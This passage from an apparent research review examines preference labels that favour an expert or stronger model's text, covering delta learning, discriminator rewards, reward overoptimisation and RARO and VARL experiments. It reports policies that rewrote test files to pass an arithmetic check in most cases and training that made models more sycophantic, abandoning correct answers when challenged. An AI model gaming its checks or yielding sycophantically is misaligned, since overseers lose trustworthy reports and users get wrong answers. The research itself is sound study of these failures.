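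The paper reports odds ratios that set the machine's odds of winning against the human's, which makes preferences look more lopsided than they are. An odds ratio of 1.87, for instance, means that the machine won 58% of the time. Converted in this way, the machine's share of wins was:

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Which is closer in style? | 29% | 74% |
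| MFA-trained | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General | Which is closer in style? | 51% | 80% |
| General | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

If someone had turned these excerpts into preference pairs and always marked the trained writer's text as better, MFA-trained readers would have agreed with 73% of the quality labels for the prompted models, and general readers with 43%. For the fine-tuned model, agreement would have dropped to 42% among MFA-trained readers and 30% among general readers. The human writers were equally qualified in every case, so whether their credential predicts the better text depends on who is reading and whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned.

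MFA-trained readers modestly preferred the fine-tuned model's writing, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%. They agreed with one another reasonably well on these pairs, with a kappa of 0.67. General readers' kappa was only 0.12, so their 70% is an average over people who often disagreed about the same excerpt.

The contest also wasn't quite fair to the writers. They had 20 sample passages, while the fine-tuned models had the author's entire published work. The researchers regenerated model outputs that left out required content or copied the author's phrases, and had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward wording. Both sides received the content of the excerpt in advance, which removes much of what makes fiction difficult to write. The results show that "a trained writer wrote it" is an unreliable label of quality for a 450-word passage, but not that a machine can write a better novel than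 an MFA graduate.

In other blind comparisons, where the models had no author-specific training, readers also showed no clear preference for human writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the machine's passages. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and machine stories on 11 aspects of creativity without knowing their source. The ratings differed significantly on only two, elaboration and authenticity, and the machine stories scored higher on both. Language models acting as judges strongly favoured the machine stories. Using a language model's verdict instead of the rule that people write better would therefore replace a preference for human writing with a preference for machine writing.

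### Clichés and detectable machine style

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon think fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference because it removed the telltale habits of machine prose. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' excerpts and none of the human ones.

In the prompted condition, the odds that MFA-trained readers would choose an excerpt for its style were 6.3 times as high when its detection score was 0 as when it was 1. General readers showed no such aversion to high scores. After fine-tuning, the link between detection scores and the experts' preferences largely disappeared.

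The factor of 6.3 is weaker evidence than it appears. Pangram separated the prompted models from people almost perfectly, so its score is nearly equivalent to authorship. The experts' overall preference for human text in that condition was also a factor of about 6.3 (an odds ratio of 0.16). The analysis therefore doesn't show whether experts disliked the telltale habits or something else about the machine excerpts that Pangram also flagged.

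A further analysis estimated how much of the effect was due to particular features of the text. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of it before fine-tuning and practically none afterwards. Three features together, including clichés, accounted for 25.4%. So clichés explain some of the experts' aversion, as LAMP's editors would expect, but about three quarters of it remains unexplained.

A reward model trained to prefer MFA writers' text to prompted chatbots' text could learn to penalise clichés and other common features of machine writing, and its preferences would match those of expert readers fairly often. Those features are mostly gone from the fine-tuned excerpts, so the model would have far fewer cues there. If it still picked the human text, it would be choosing the excerpt that both groups of readers liked less.

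## Pairs in which the stronger source wins by rule

Some of the best evidence about credential labels comes from pairs in which two language models each write a response and the stronger model's response wins by rule. A dataset builder can generate as many of these pairs as the budget allows, replace either model, or swap the labels and train again, which isn't possible with human writers such as novelists or maths teachers.

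### Three ways to pair the sources

Sun and van der Schaar published an early experiment of this kind in 2024. GPT-4 supplied the demonstrations by answering prompts from two Anthropic collections, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. The models in training were small even for the time: GPT-2 for harmlessness and a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters for helpfulness. Each came in two versions, the initial model and a copy fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers. Three sources of text allow three pairings:

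| Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference in origin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Initial model | High |
| GPT-4 | Fine-tuned model | Higher, relative to the difference in quality |
| Fine-tuned model | Initial model | Low |

Pairs containing GPT-4's own text were expected to teach a reward model GPT-4's verbs and formatting. Pairing the fine-tuned model with the initial one reduces this risk, because both texts come from the same small model, before and after training, and a small model can pick up only some of GPT-4's habits. The habits it can't pick up appear in neither text, so the reward model can't learn to reward them. But any habit the fine-tuned model did pick up still separates it from the initial model, whether or not that habit makes the answers better.

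To compare the reward models, the study had each one choose the best of n answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. The reward model trained on pairs that prefer the fine-tuned model's answer to the initial model's did best, and it matched or beat one trained on human preferences. Public reward models, called "golden" reward models, scored the chosen answers as a stand-in for the truth, so the result also depends on their biases.

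GPT-4 then judged some of the answers. Against an ordinary answer from the fine-tuned model, the answer chosen by the best reward model won 68% of the time and lost 18% on harmlessness, and won 93% and lost 3% on helpfulness. Against the answer chosen by the human-preference reward model, it won 42% and lost 23% on harmlessness, but won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness. This check excluded the reward models trained on GPT-4's own text, so the ranking of the three pairings is based only on the golden reward models. GPT-4 may also have favoured answers that sound like its own, which a reward model trained to detect the effects of imitating GPT-4 would tend to choose.

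Sun and van der Schaar also report a result that fits the warning less well. They ran DPO directly on pairs that ranked GPT-4's answers above the initial model's, and in both tasks the golden reward models scored the resulting policy higher than one trained by DPO on human preferences. GPT-4 was so much better than GPT-2 that a policy could probably improve a lot by becoming more like GPT-4 in almost any respect.

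SPIN, the self-play method, ranks human-annotated answers above the model's own. It works in rounds, each starting from the model that the previous round improved. The sources stay fixed within each round, but the difference in quality between them should shrink from one round to the next, so later rounds come closer to the pairing that Sun and van der Schaar consider the riskiest.

### Telling a teacher from an equally accurate student

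Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, measured how well a reward model separates sources when both answers are correct. They used Llama 3 models with 70 and 8 billion parameters as teachers, and models with 1 and 3 billion as students. After fine-tuning the students on the teachers' answers, they trained reward models on pairs labelled by two rules: a student's correct answer beats its wrong one, and a teacher's correct answer beats a student's correct one. They used the second rule, a credential label, because a student sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

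Across four teacher–student combinations and two question sets, the reward models scored between 0.66 and 0.76 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. They scored between 0.70 and 0.94 at telling the teacher's answers from the student's, and this was the higher of the two scores in seven of the eight cases.

The 0.94 comes from the 8-billion-parameter teacher and its larger student on school maths problems. The teacher answered 81% correctly and the fine-tuned student 80%, so there was hardly any difference in accuracy to detect. The figure fell to 0.70 with the 70-billion-parameter teacher, which got 93% right. If the reward model were responding to sounder reasoning, the better teacher should have been easier to recognise, so style seems the likelier explanation. Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of teacher answers in the training data, which greatly affected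 how well the reward model distinguished teacher from student but had very little effect on how well it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Learning from two weak models

Geng and colleagues used no strong source. Their delta learning hypothesis is that preference pairs can improve a model even if neither response is better than what the model already writes, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one. The difference between the two, or delta, gives the model a direction for improvement, which it can follow beyond the quality of the chosen response.

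The first test used bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B normally produced 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, while using DPO to train it to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1. DPO with the labels reversed gave 1.1, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1.

This supports the hypothesis, but frequent use of bold headings is also a typical authorship marker. A difference of one heading per pair was enough to make the model turn nearly every word into a heading.

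The main test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 that hasn't yet had preference training. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts but had two small models from one family answer them, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. These are average scores on 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
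| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original data, scored by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

Preference data from the best pair of small models worked as well as data from much stronger models. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than a third of the 6.2-point gain. On that benchmark, a language model judges the answers and may favour style. But Tülu's score also rose from 31.2% to 42.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 76.0% to 83.4% on school maths, where style doesn't affect the score.

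The developers of Olmo 3, an openly documented family of language models, adopted the method because, according to *Olmo 3*, further imitation of the stronger model's responses had stopped helping. They paired those responses with the worst ones they could get, to widen the delta. The chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones came from a model about a fiftieth of its size.

### Why wrong labels can still help

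Always preferring the larger model's response produces many wrong labels. In the best small-model dataset, about one in five labels differed from GPT-4o's. Training can still succeed because many of the errors cancel out.

Suppose the larger model answers correctly 70% of the time and the smaller one 60%, independently of each other. In 1,000 pairs, only the larger model is right in 280 and only the smaller one in 180. The labels therefore favour the wrong answer in nearly 40% of the pairs where exactly one model is right. But the pairs that push the policy towards correct answers still outnumber those that push it away by 100. That is 10% of all pairs, which equals the difference between the two models' accuracies.

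The same cancellation happens in DPO. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every pair has a score gap of zero and carries the same weight. If $C$ is the source of the chosen responses and $R$ the source of the rejected ones, the average first update for a prompt points in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim C}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim R}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

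Here $\nabla \log \pi(y|x)$ is the change in the policy's parameters that raises the probability of $y$ fastest. The formula contains only an average for each source, so it doesn't matter which response was better in a particular pair. Later in training, pairs are weighted differently, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

The rule works, then, if the average difference between the sources is towards higher quality. That difference includes everything that distinguishes them. If the larger model uses headings in 60% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, the surplus for headings is 400 pairs, four times the surplus for correctness. The policy learns to use more headings as well as to be correct more often. Extra headings may do no harm, but training fails when the sources' other differences do more harm than their difference in quality does good.

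Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, in which a student model learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. They measure each model by the cosine $\alpha$ between its parameters and the true ones, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. With $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one, training improves the student if

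$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, N > 0$$

The first term is the teachers' difference in quality multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the student approaches perfection. $N$ is the overlap between the student's errors and the difference between the teachers' errors. It is positive when imitating the better teacher would worsen the student's existing errors.

If the teachers' errors point in random directions, $N$ is close to zero in a model with many parameters. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs would help the student once the model has more than 2,000 parameters.

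But the errors of real language models aren't random, because the models learn from much the same text and often from one another's outputs. In the same example, if the two teachers' errors are unrelated, a cosine of only about 0.16 between the student's errors and the teachers' difference cancels the entire benefit. So the theorem shows how delta learning can work, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a given pair of models will work.

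Some pairs made Tülu worse. This happened when it was trained to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 72B over those from the 32B or 14B model, even though the 72B model is the strongest in the family. Geng and colleagues noticed that training lowered the probability Tülu gave to both responses in a pair. They suspect that Tülu was unlearning good behaviour, since both responses were much better than its own.

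### When the larger model has the worse habit

Larger models are better at most things, but they also tend to abandon correct answers more easily when challenged. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. They then objected in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often each model switched to a wrong answer. Qwen 3 32B switched 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B. These two models wrote Olmo 3's delta learning pairs.

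The preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model contains 125,000 of those pairs. Another 125,000 come from a pool of 23 models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 10,000 are longer conversations. Blank and colleagues trained the model on different parts of this mixture:

| Preference data | Switches to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Full mixture | 32% |
| Delta learning pairs only | 35% |
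| Delta learning pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full mixture's increase. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of sources, the log of the ratio between the two sources' switching rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate, as the log-ratio result would suggest. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because sources that differ more in switching rate probably differ more in other ways too. The reversed labels are stronger evidence, because the effect changed direction while the texts stayed the same.

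Someone who read the pairs would probably not notice the problem. Only 11 of them involve a user correcting a fact, and the model never abandons a right answer in those. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was chosen just 10.6% of the time. The labels therefore mostly favoured honesty where the issue came up, yet the model still became more sycophantic. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made little difference. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the data, but they don't identify which features of the text carry it.

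Passing on a bad habit of the model that wrote the chosen responses is a harder problem than wrong labels, because it can happen even when a developer checks every pair and finds the chosen response better each time.

### Two sources or many

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the trouble comes from using only two sources. If a marker appears in a share $p_C$ of the chosen source's responses and $p_R$ of the rejected source's, a rule that looks only at the marker predicts the label with accuracy

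$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_C - p_R|$$

More data from the same two models won't reduce this accuracy. Averaging across all prompts can also hide the problem. One model may use more headings in maths and fewer in coding, so headings predict nothing overall but are a good clue within each subject.

If many models write the responses and a judge picks the winners, each model is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so its habits predict the label less well. Curci and colleagues concede that this doesn't remove habits that strong models share. If better models usually write longer answers, length will predict the label however many models are used.

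Researchers took a preference dataset built with many source models and a language model as the judge, and regenerated all the responses using two models at a time. The original data improved the small OLMo 2 model it was designed for by 4.8 points on average across four benchmarks. The two-model versions lowered that model's score by 0.1 points on average. Six other models also improved with the original data, but when Qwen 3 4B and 0.6B supplied the responses, three got worse and the other three gained little or nothing.

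On school maths problems, a simple classifier could often identify the source of a response from 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs. It separated the chosen from the rejected responses with a score of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where guessing gives 50%. Curci and colleagues picked the second pair to show how extreme the problem can get. They didn't test whether changing the formatting improved training, so the link between these markers and the poor results is plausible but unproven.

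Their results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose two-model data performed about as well as OLMo 2's judged data on a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring 55.0 against 54.8. The studies used different source models, prompts and benchmarks, and either result may depend on those choices. Two-model data can work, but developers can't assume it will.

Having a judge relabel pairs from the same two sources doesn't seem to help. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, Tülu scored 62.9 instead of 63.4. GPT-4o still chose the larger model's response in about four in five pairs, so a marker that perfectly identified the larger model would have predicted that share of the labels.

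Adding more source models helps somewhat, even without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always preferred the response from the higher tier. The gain rose from 0.55 points with the average two-model dataset to 1.45 for one trained model, from 0.82 to 2.00 for a second, and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third, while a fourth showed no improvement. All the gains remained well below those from the original data, so the judge, or something else about that data, must also matter.

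### Weak models as a supply of bad examples

Some developers use weak models to write bad examples but still have the responses scored. In *EduAlign*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for educational chatbots on 27,390 responses. GPT-5 wrote 12,390 of them, and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters answered the same questions to supply the other 15,000 as low-quality examples. Every response received scores from 0 to 5 for helpfulness, personalisation and creativity under written criteria.

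A good answer from a weak model can therefore earn a good score, which would be impossible with a credential label. But if most of the weak models' answers are as poor as Song and colleagues intended, the source still predicts the score, and the reward model could learn to give low scores to anything that reads like a small Qwen model's output.

The reward model evidently learned to do more than recognise the Qwen models. Ten experts rated 500 responses to questions it had not seen in training, and its scores correlated with theirs at 0.76 for helpfulness, 0.84 for personalisation and 0.89 for creativity. GPT-5 wrote all 500 responses, so recognising the Qwen models couldn't have helped.

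For the same reason, the test can't detect a bias against Qwen's style. That matters because the chatbots that Song and colleagues later trained were also Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. A reward model with such a bias would have given them lower scores for traits they share with smaller Qwen models, including harmless ones.

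## What happens when a model is trained against an authorship reward

A reward model that sorts existing texts well can still fail when developers train a policy to raise its score. The sorting test uses texts much like those in the reward model's training data, but training a policy favours any text that scores highly, including kinds that neither the expert nor the novice would write.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised a policy against a small model, that model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

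### Overshooting the expert

Even a perfect authorship reward can give its highest scores to texts that aren't typical of the expert, because it measures the log ratio of the expert's probability of writing a text to the untrained policy's. Suppose expert answers average 530 tokens, the untrained policy's answers average 430, and both lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200. The log ratio then rises by 0.0025 with every extra token, so a 1,500-token answer scores 2.4 points higher than a 530-token one. Experts almost never write answers that long, but the score is high because the untrained policy is even less likely to.

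How far the policy follows this slope depends on $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The best policy is the starting policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO. When the reward is the log ratio between the expert and the starting policy, this gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_E(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

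At $\beta = 1$ the starting policy cancels out, and the best policy is exactly the expert. At lower values, the best policy overshoots the expert. In the example, it averages 530 tokens at $\beta = 1$ and 1,430 at $\beta = 0.1$. Most of the experiments below use a $\beta$ of 0.01 or less.

Refitting the reward model as the policy changes should prevent the overshoot. Once the policy writes like the expert, the ratio is 1 for every text, so every text gets the same reward. If the policy's answers become longer than the expert's, longer answers start to get lower rewards.

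### A discriminator that anyone can inspect

Wiliński and colleagues compared frozen and refitted rewards using PARED, their method whose discriminator takes only eight measurements of each response as input. The discriminator is a logistic regression on those measurements, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all, so anyone can see what it rewards. The reward is $\log D$, where $D$ is the estimated probability that the response is a demonstration.

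GPT-5.1, not people, wrote all 4,000 "expert" demonstrations. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once with instructions for an adult user and once with instructions for a child. Each audience had its own discriminator.

A discriminator's AUC is the share of cases in which it ranks a random demonstration above a random policy answer, and guessing gives 0.5. On new prompts, the AUC for both audiences together was 0.875. Some of that success seems to come from recognising GPT-5.1, which wrote the demonstrations, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote the policy answers. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the audience instructions and one without, the AUC was 0.676.

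The discriminators were much less useful for choosing among one model's answers. Overall, the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred their choice in 58.2% of comparisons, excluding those where its verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

### Frozen and refitted rewards

The training experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the policy, either in its original form or after fine-tuning on the demonstrations. It wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. In one version, Wiliński and colleagues froze the discriminator after its first fit, and in the other they kept refitting it on a mixture of the original data and the policy's recent answers.

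The frozen discriminator rewarded length, and the fine-tuned policy's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. Ignoring interactions between length and the other measurements, the discriminator's coefficients imply that this increase raises the log-odds that a response is a demonstration by about 2.4 for adults and 2.1 for children. By the end of training, the AUC had fallen to 0.076, which means that the discriminator scored the policy's answer above the demonstration about 92% of the time.

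With refitting, answers from the same starting policy averaged 648 tokens at the end, and the AUC stayed near 0.54. The judge's verdicts also differed greatly. These are the shares of decided comparisons that each trained policy won against the original Qwen model:

| Starting policy | Discriminator sees length | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
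| Original | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone won 79.0% of the time, so training against the frozen reward undid most of the benefit of fine-tuning. In a direct comparison, the model trained against the refitted reward beat the one trained against the frozen reward 84.2% of the time.

The failure occurred only under particular conditions. When training started from the original model, the frozen reward produced no such growth in length, and a direct comparison between the frozen and refitted versions found no clear winner. The fine-tuned policy already resembled the demonstrations closely, with an AUC of only 0.52 at the start of the refitted run. Sun and van der Schaar had warned that an authorship reward is riskiest in this situation because little difference in quality is left to learn from. Wiliński and colleagues did not test that explanation.

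Leaving length out worked about as well as refitting and was much simpler. But it requires someone to notice that length is the problem, which is easy with eight named measurements. A reward model that reads raw text has no such list, so refitting is more useful there.

The 85.8% is also weaker evidence for learning from demonstrations than it looks. Wiliński and colleagues also rewarded the policy with only the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, two of the discriminator's own inputs. Starting from the original model, this reward matched PARED at 72.4%. Starting from the fine-tuned model, it reached 73.8%, well behind PARED. But with Google's Gemma 3 4B as the policy, the ratings alone reached 75.9% after fine-tuning, while PARED reached only 61.8%.

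The fine-tuned policy also didn't improve by matching the demonstrations more closely. During refitted training, the distance between its answers and the demonstrations on the eight measurements roughly tripled, partly because the answers got longer. No people judged the answers. The policy may have gotten better in ways that the distance doesn't capture, or Gemini's judgments may simply favor the resulting style.

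### Keeping the discriminator up to date

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports the same contrast with a discriminator that reads whole responses. Training against a frozen discriminator produced the overlong answers described earlier, while a student trained against a refitted one remained stable for thousands of steps. The researchers still guarded against excess length by choosing the version of each student with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose responses were an acceptable length.

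The refitted students seem to have learned more than the teacher's phrases. A student trained to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers shared more short word sequences with them than the refitted student did, but GPT-4o gave the imitating student a lower score. When people compared the refitted students with the imitating students and the original models, the refitted student won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost all match-ups.

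Refitting the discriminator only on the student's latest answers can let old faults return. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a student that stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. The discriminator then trains on refusals and may stop penalising invented facts, so the student can start inventing them again.

The remedy is to keep training on old answers. With new answers only, the discriminator fell below chance on the student's newest answers six times during training. When old answers made up half of each batch, this happened once, and the students' average chat benchmark scores were 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher.

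Answer length can become unstable even when the discriminator trains on both old and new answers. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write stories that a discriminator would classify as human-written. When the discriminator received the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down as the policy and discriminator adapted to each other. Training was steadier when the discriminator instead received short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone.

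### Passing as the teacher

Even when training is stable, the policy could settle into copying the expert's style without learning anything useful. Several experiments have tested this on tasks with right and wrong answers, and their results conflict.

In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), researchers train a small student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to pass as a much stronger teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash. After each answer, they ask the teacher whether it wrote the answer, and the reward is the log of the probability it gives to "yes". For database queries, they ask whether the teacher would plausibly have written the query. The teacher never writes an answer, and the student gets no information about which answers are correct.

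The student's accuracy on new questions rose in all 12 runs, three for each of four tasks. The paper compares this with a reward that asks the teacher whether the answer is correct, with imitation of the teacher's answers, and with a reward for being correct:

| Task | Before training | "Did you write this?" | "Is this correct?" | Imitation | Actual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 57.9% | 70.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% |
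| School maths | 55.7% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 68.6% | 71.9% |
| Python programs | 38.8% | 44.3% | 45.7% | 41.6% | 47.0% |
| Database queries | 47.9% | 59.8% | 40.6% | 61.6% | 59.0% |

The 40.6% average includes one run that scored zero because the student wrote its queries in a format the automatic grader rejects. The other two runs averaged 60.9%. Asking about authorship therefore worked about as well as asking about correctness, with no sign that it worked better.

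This is probably because the teacher's answer to the authorship question depends heavily on whether the student is right. On school maths, the teacher's probabilities separated its own answers from the untrained student's with an AUC of only 0.645, but separated the student's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.83. The pattern was similar for Python and database queries, and reversed only for the commonsense questions.

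Unlike the discriminators discussed so far, the teacher was not trained to tell the two sources apart. A trained discriminator learns whatever features separate them best. The teacher seems to rely instead on a general estimate of what it would output, and its outputs would usually be correct.

The paper tests whether style could explain the reward. The researchers took 100 correct answers per task and made each one wrong with the smallest edit they could, such as changing the last number. Separately, they added a one-line heading to each answer. The errors lowered the reward by an average of 1.2 to 4.3 units, while the heading moved it up or down by 0.6 to 0.8. But a heading is a weak test of style, and changing only the final number makes an answer contradict its own working, so the teacher may have been reacting to the contradiction.

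A broader check used 22 surface features, including length, formatting and hedging words. After these were accounted for, whether an answer was correct explained a further 14 to 20% of the variation in the reward. The surface features explained only another 1 to 5% after correctness was accounted for. This is better evidence that correctness matters, although 22 features can't cover everything that makes a text sound like DeepSeek.

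There are signs that style would take over with more training. Between the first and second pass through the database questions, the average probability that the teacher gave to the student's wrong queries rose from 36–40% to 47–49%, which means they had become more convincing. Accuracy also often peaked before the end of training, and each run had only 8,000 scored answers.

A second teacher, GPT-5 Mini, gave mixed results in single runs. The student's accuracy rose by 6.9 to 15.6 points on three tasks but fell from 55.7% to 33.1% on school maths. The student had started writing its final answers in a mathematical notation that the grader doesn't accept, so much of the maths may still have been right. GPT-5 Mini had also labelled 85% of the student's maths answers as its own before training, so the student could gain little extra reward by improving.

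### Comparing answers with the expert's

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes RARO, a method in which a critic compares the policy's answer with an expert's. The critic writes out its reasoning, then either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives 1 point if the critic picks the policy's answer and 0.6 for a tie. The critic receives 1 point for picking the expert's answer and roughly half a point for a tie. One language model plays both roles and is trained on both.

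The first task was to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. Training against the authorship reward raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2.0% correct to 54.4%. Imitating the expert answers gave 40.7%, and training with a program that checks the arithmetic gave 57.7%. On harder maths problems, the authorship reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 57.5%, while training that checked answers against the correct ones reached 66.2%.

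On the same maths problems, credential labels worked badly when used directly in DPO. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds, and in each they ranked the expert's answer above the policy's own. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.3% before the first round and at most 36.9% after each round.

Style had little chance to affect the reward in these two tasks, because the critic receives only the final answer, not the policy's reasoning, and an answer such as "y = x" has hardly any style. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers to the number puzzle, and Cai and colleagues dropped the puzzles it couldn't solve, so an incorrect expression always comes from the policy, however much the policy has improved. The researchers didn't separately test whether the critic responded to style.

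They also used the critic to run knockout tournaments among the policy's own answers. None of these came from the expert, so recognising the expert couldn't help. The critic had evidently learned to recognise correct answers, because its choices improved accuracy. On the number puzzle, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 75.0%. On the harder maths, choosing from 16 answers raised the largest model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

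Style can vary much more in poetry. The experts were poets whose work appears on the Poetry Foundation's website, and the critic compared whole poems. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to the human one 25.0% of the time after training, up from 1.2% before. Training by imitation raised the figure to only 5.9%. But when the critic chose the model's best poem by tournament, the figure stayed at 25.0%. The critic may have learned to distinguish published poets' work from this model's without learning what makes one of the model's poems better than another. The candidates may also have been too similar for the choice to matter.

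The critic also had to keep training on the policy's old answers. Without them, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, until the critic just declared ties. In a test of the smallest model on the maths problems, removing the old answers lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with imitation.

### Adding a check for correctness

In VARL, the method that Damani and colleagues propose, the discriminator's score counts only if the answer passes a separate check:

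$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \times D(x,y)$$

A wrong answer gets no reward, however human it looks, and among correct answers, the more human-looking one gets a higher reward. Damani and colleagues use $D$ itself, which lies between 0 and 1, because the log ratio can be negative, which could give a correct answer that looks machine-written a lower reward than a wrong one.

The experiment was on bug fixing and used 22,000 corrections that people had written for faulty Python programs. Training with VARL raised the policy's accuracy from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. Training with the check alone led to similar accuracy, but the policy rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to.

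Damani and colleagues also trained a policy on the discriminator's score without the check. It learned to make small edits like a person's, but its accuracy didn't improve. This is the clearest case of a policy learning style instead of correctness from an authorship reward. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that the size of an edit is visible in the demonstrations, whereas someone has to work through a program to see whether it is correct.

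That may also explain why RARO succeeded where this discriminator failed. RARO's critic reasons before it decides, and its maths answers are short. The bug-fixing discriminator gives a score without reasoning, and it compares whole programs, which contain many clues that are easier to detect than correctness. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

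Stories have no objective check, so Damani and colleagues used a language model's verdict on whether the policy's story was better than a human one. After training on that verdict alone, more than half of the policy's stories were ominous, compared with 10% of human stories. Adding the discriminator kept the stories much closer to the human mix of tones and styles. A second judge, GPT-5.5, rated these stories better than human ones 22% of the time, up from 2% before training. The rate was only slightly higher with the verdict alone.

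An authorship reward can protect against reward hacking when the check is faulty. In one arithmetic task, the policy returned both its solution and the test file for it, so it could pass by rewriting the tests. Policies fine-tuned on demonstrations and then trained on the test results alone cheated in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. VARL cut this to 1% and raised genuine accuracy from 20% to 60%.

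This follows from the log ratio. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had written the demonstrations, and 10% of them contained cheating. Suppose half of the policy's passing answers cheat. The best discriminator that considers only whether an answer cheats gives a cheating answer $D = 0.1/(0.1+0.5) = 0.17$ and an honest one $0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 0.64$, so the honest answer gets almost four times the reward. In the actual training run, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back to almost zero. If most of the demonstrations had contained cheating, the same formula would have rewarded it.

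## How often the expert's text is better: disagreement and the pull of credentials

Training a model to write like an expert is useful only if the expert's text is better than the text it replaces. Credential-based labels mark the expert's text as better in every pair. Researchers can test whether this is right by asking other experts to judge the texts without knowing who wrote them, and counting how often they pick the expert's.

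The overall rate at which judges pick the expert's text doesn't show how often the credential label is wrong. Suppose judges pick the expert's text 70% of the time over 1,000 pairs. If every pair splits the judges 70 to 30, the label always matches the majority and only overstates the size of that majority. If instead all the judges prefer the expert's text in 700 pairs and the novice's in the other 300, the label is backwards 300 times. Measuring how often two judges agree helps tell these cases apart. Two judges picked at random agree on 58% of pairs in the first case ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$) and on every pair in the second.

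### Professional work with the names removed

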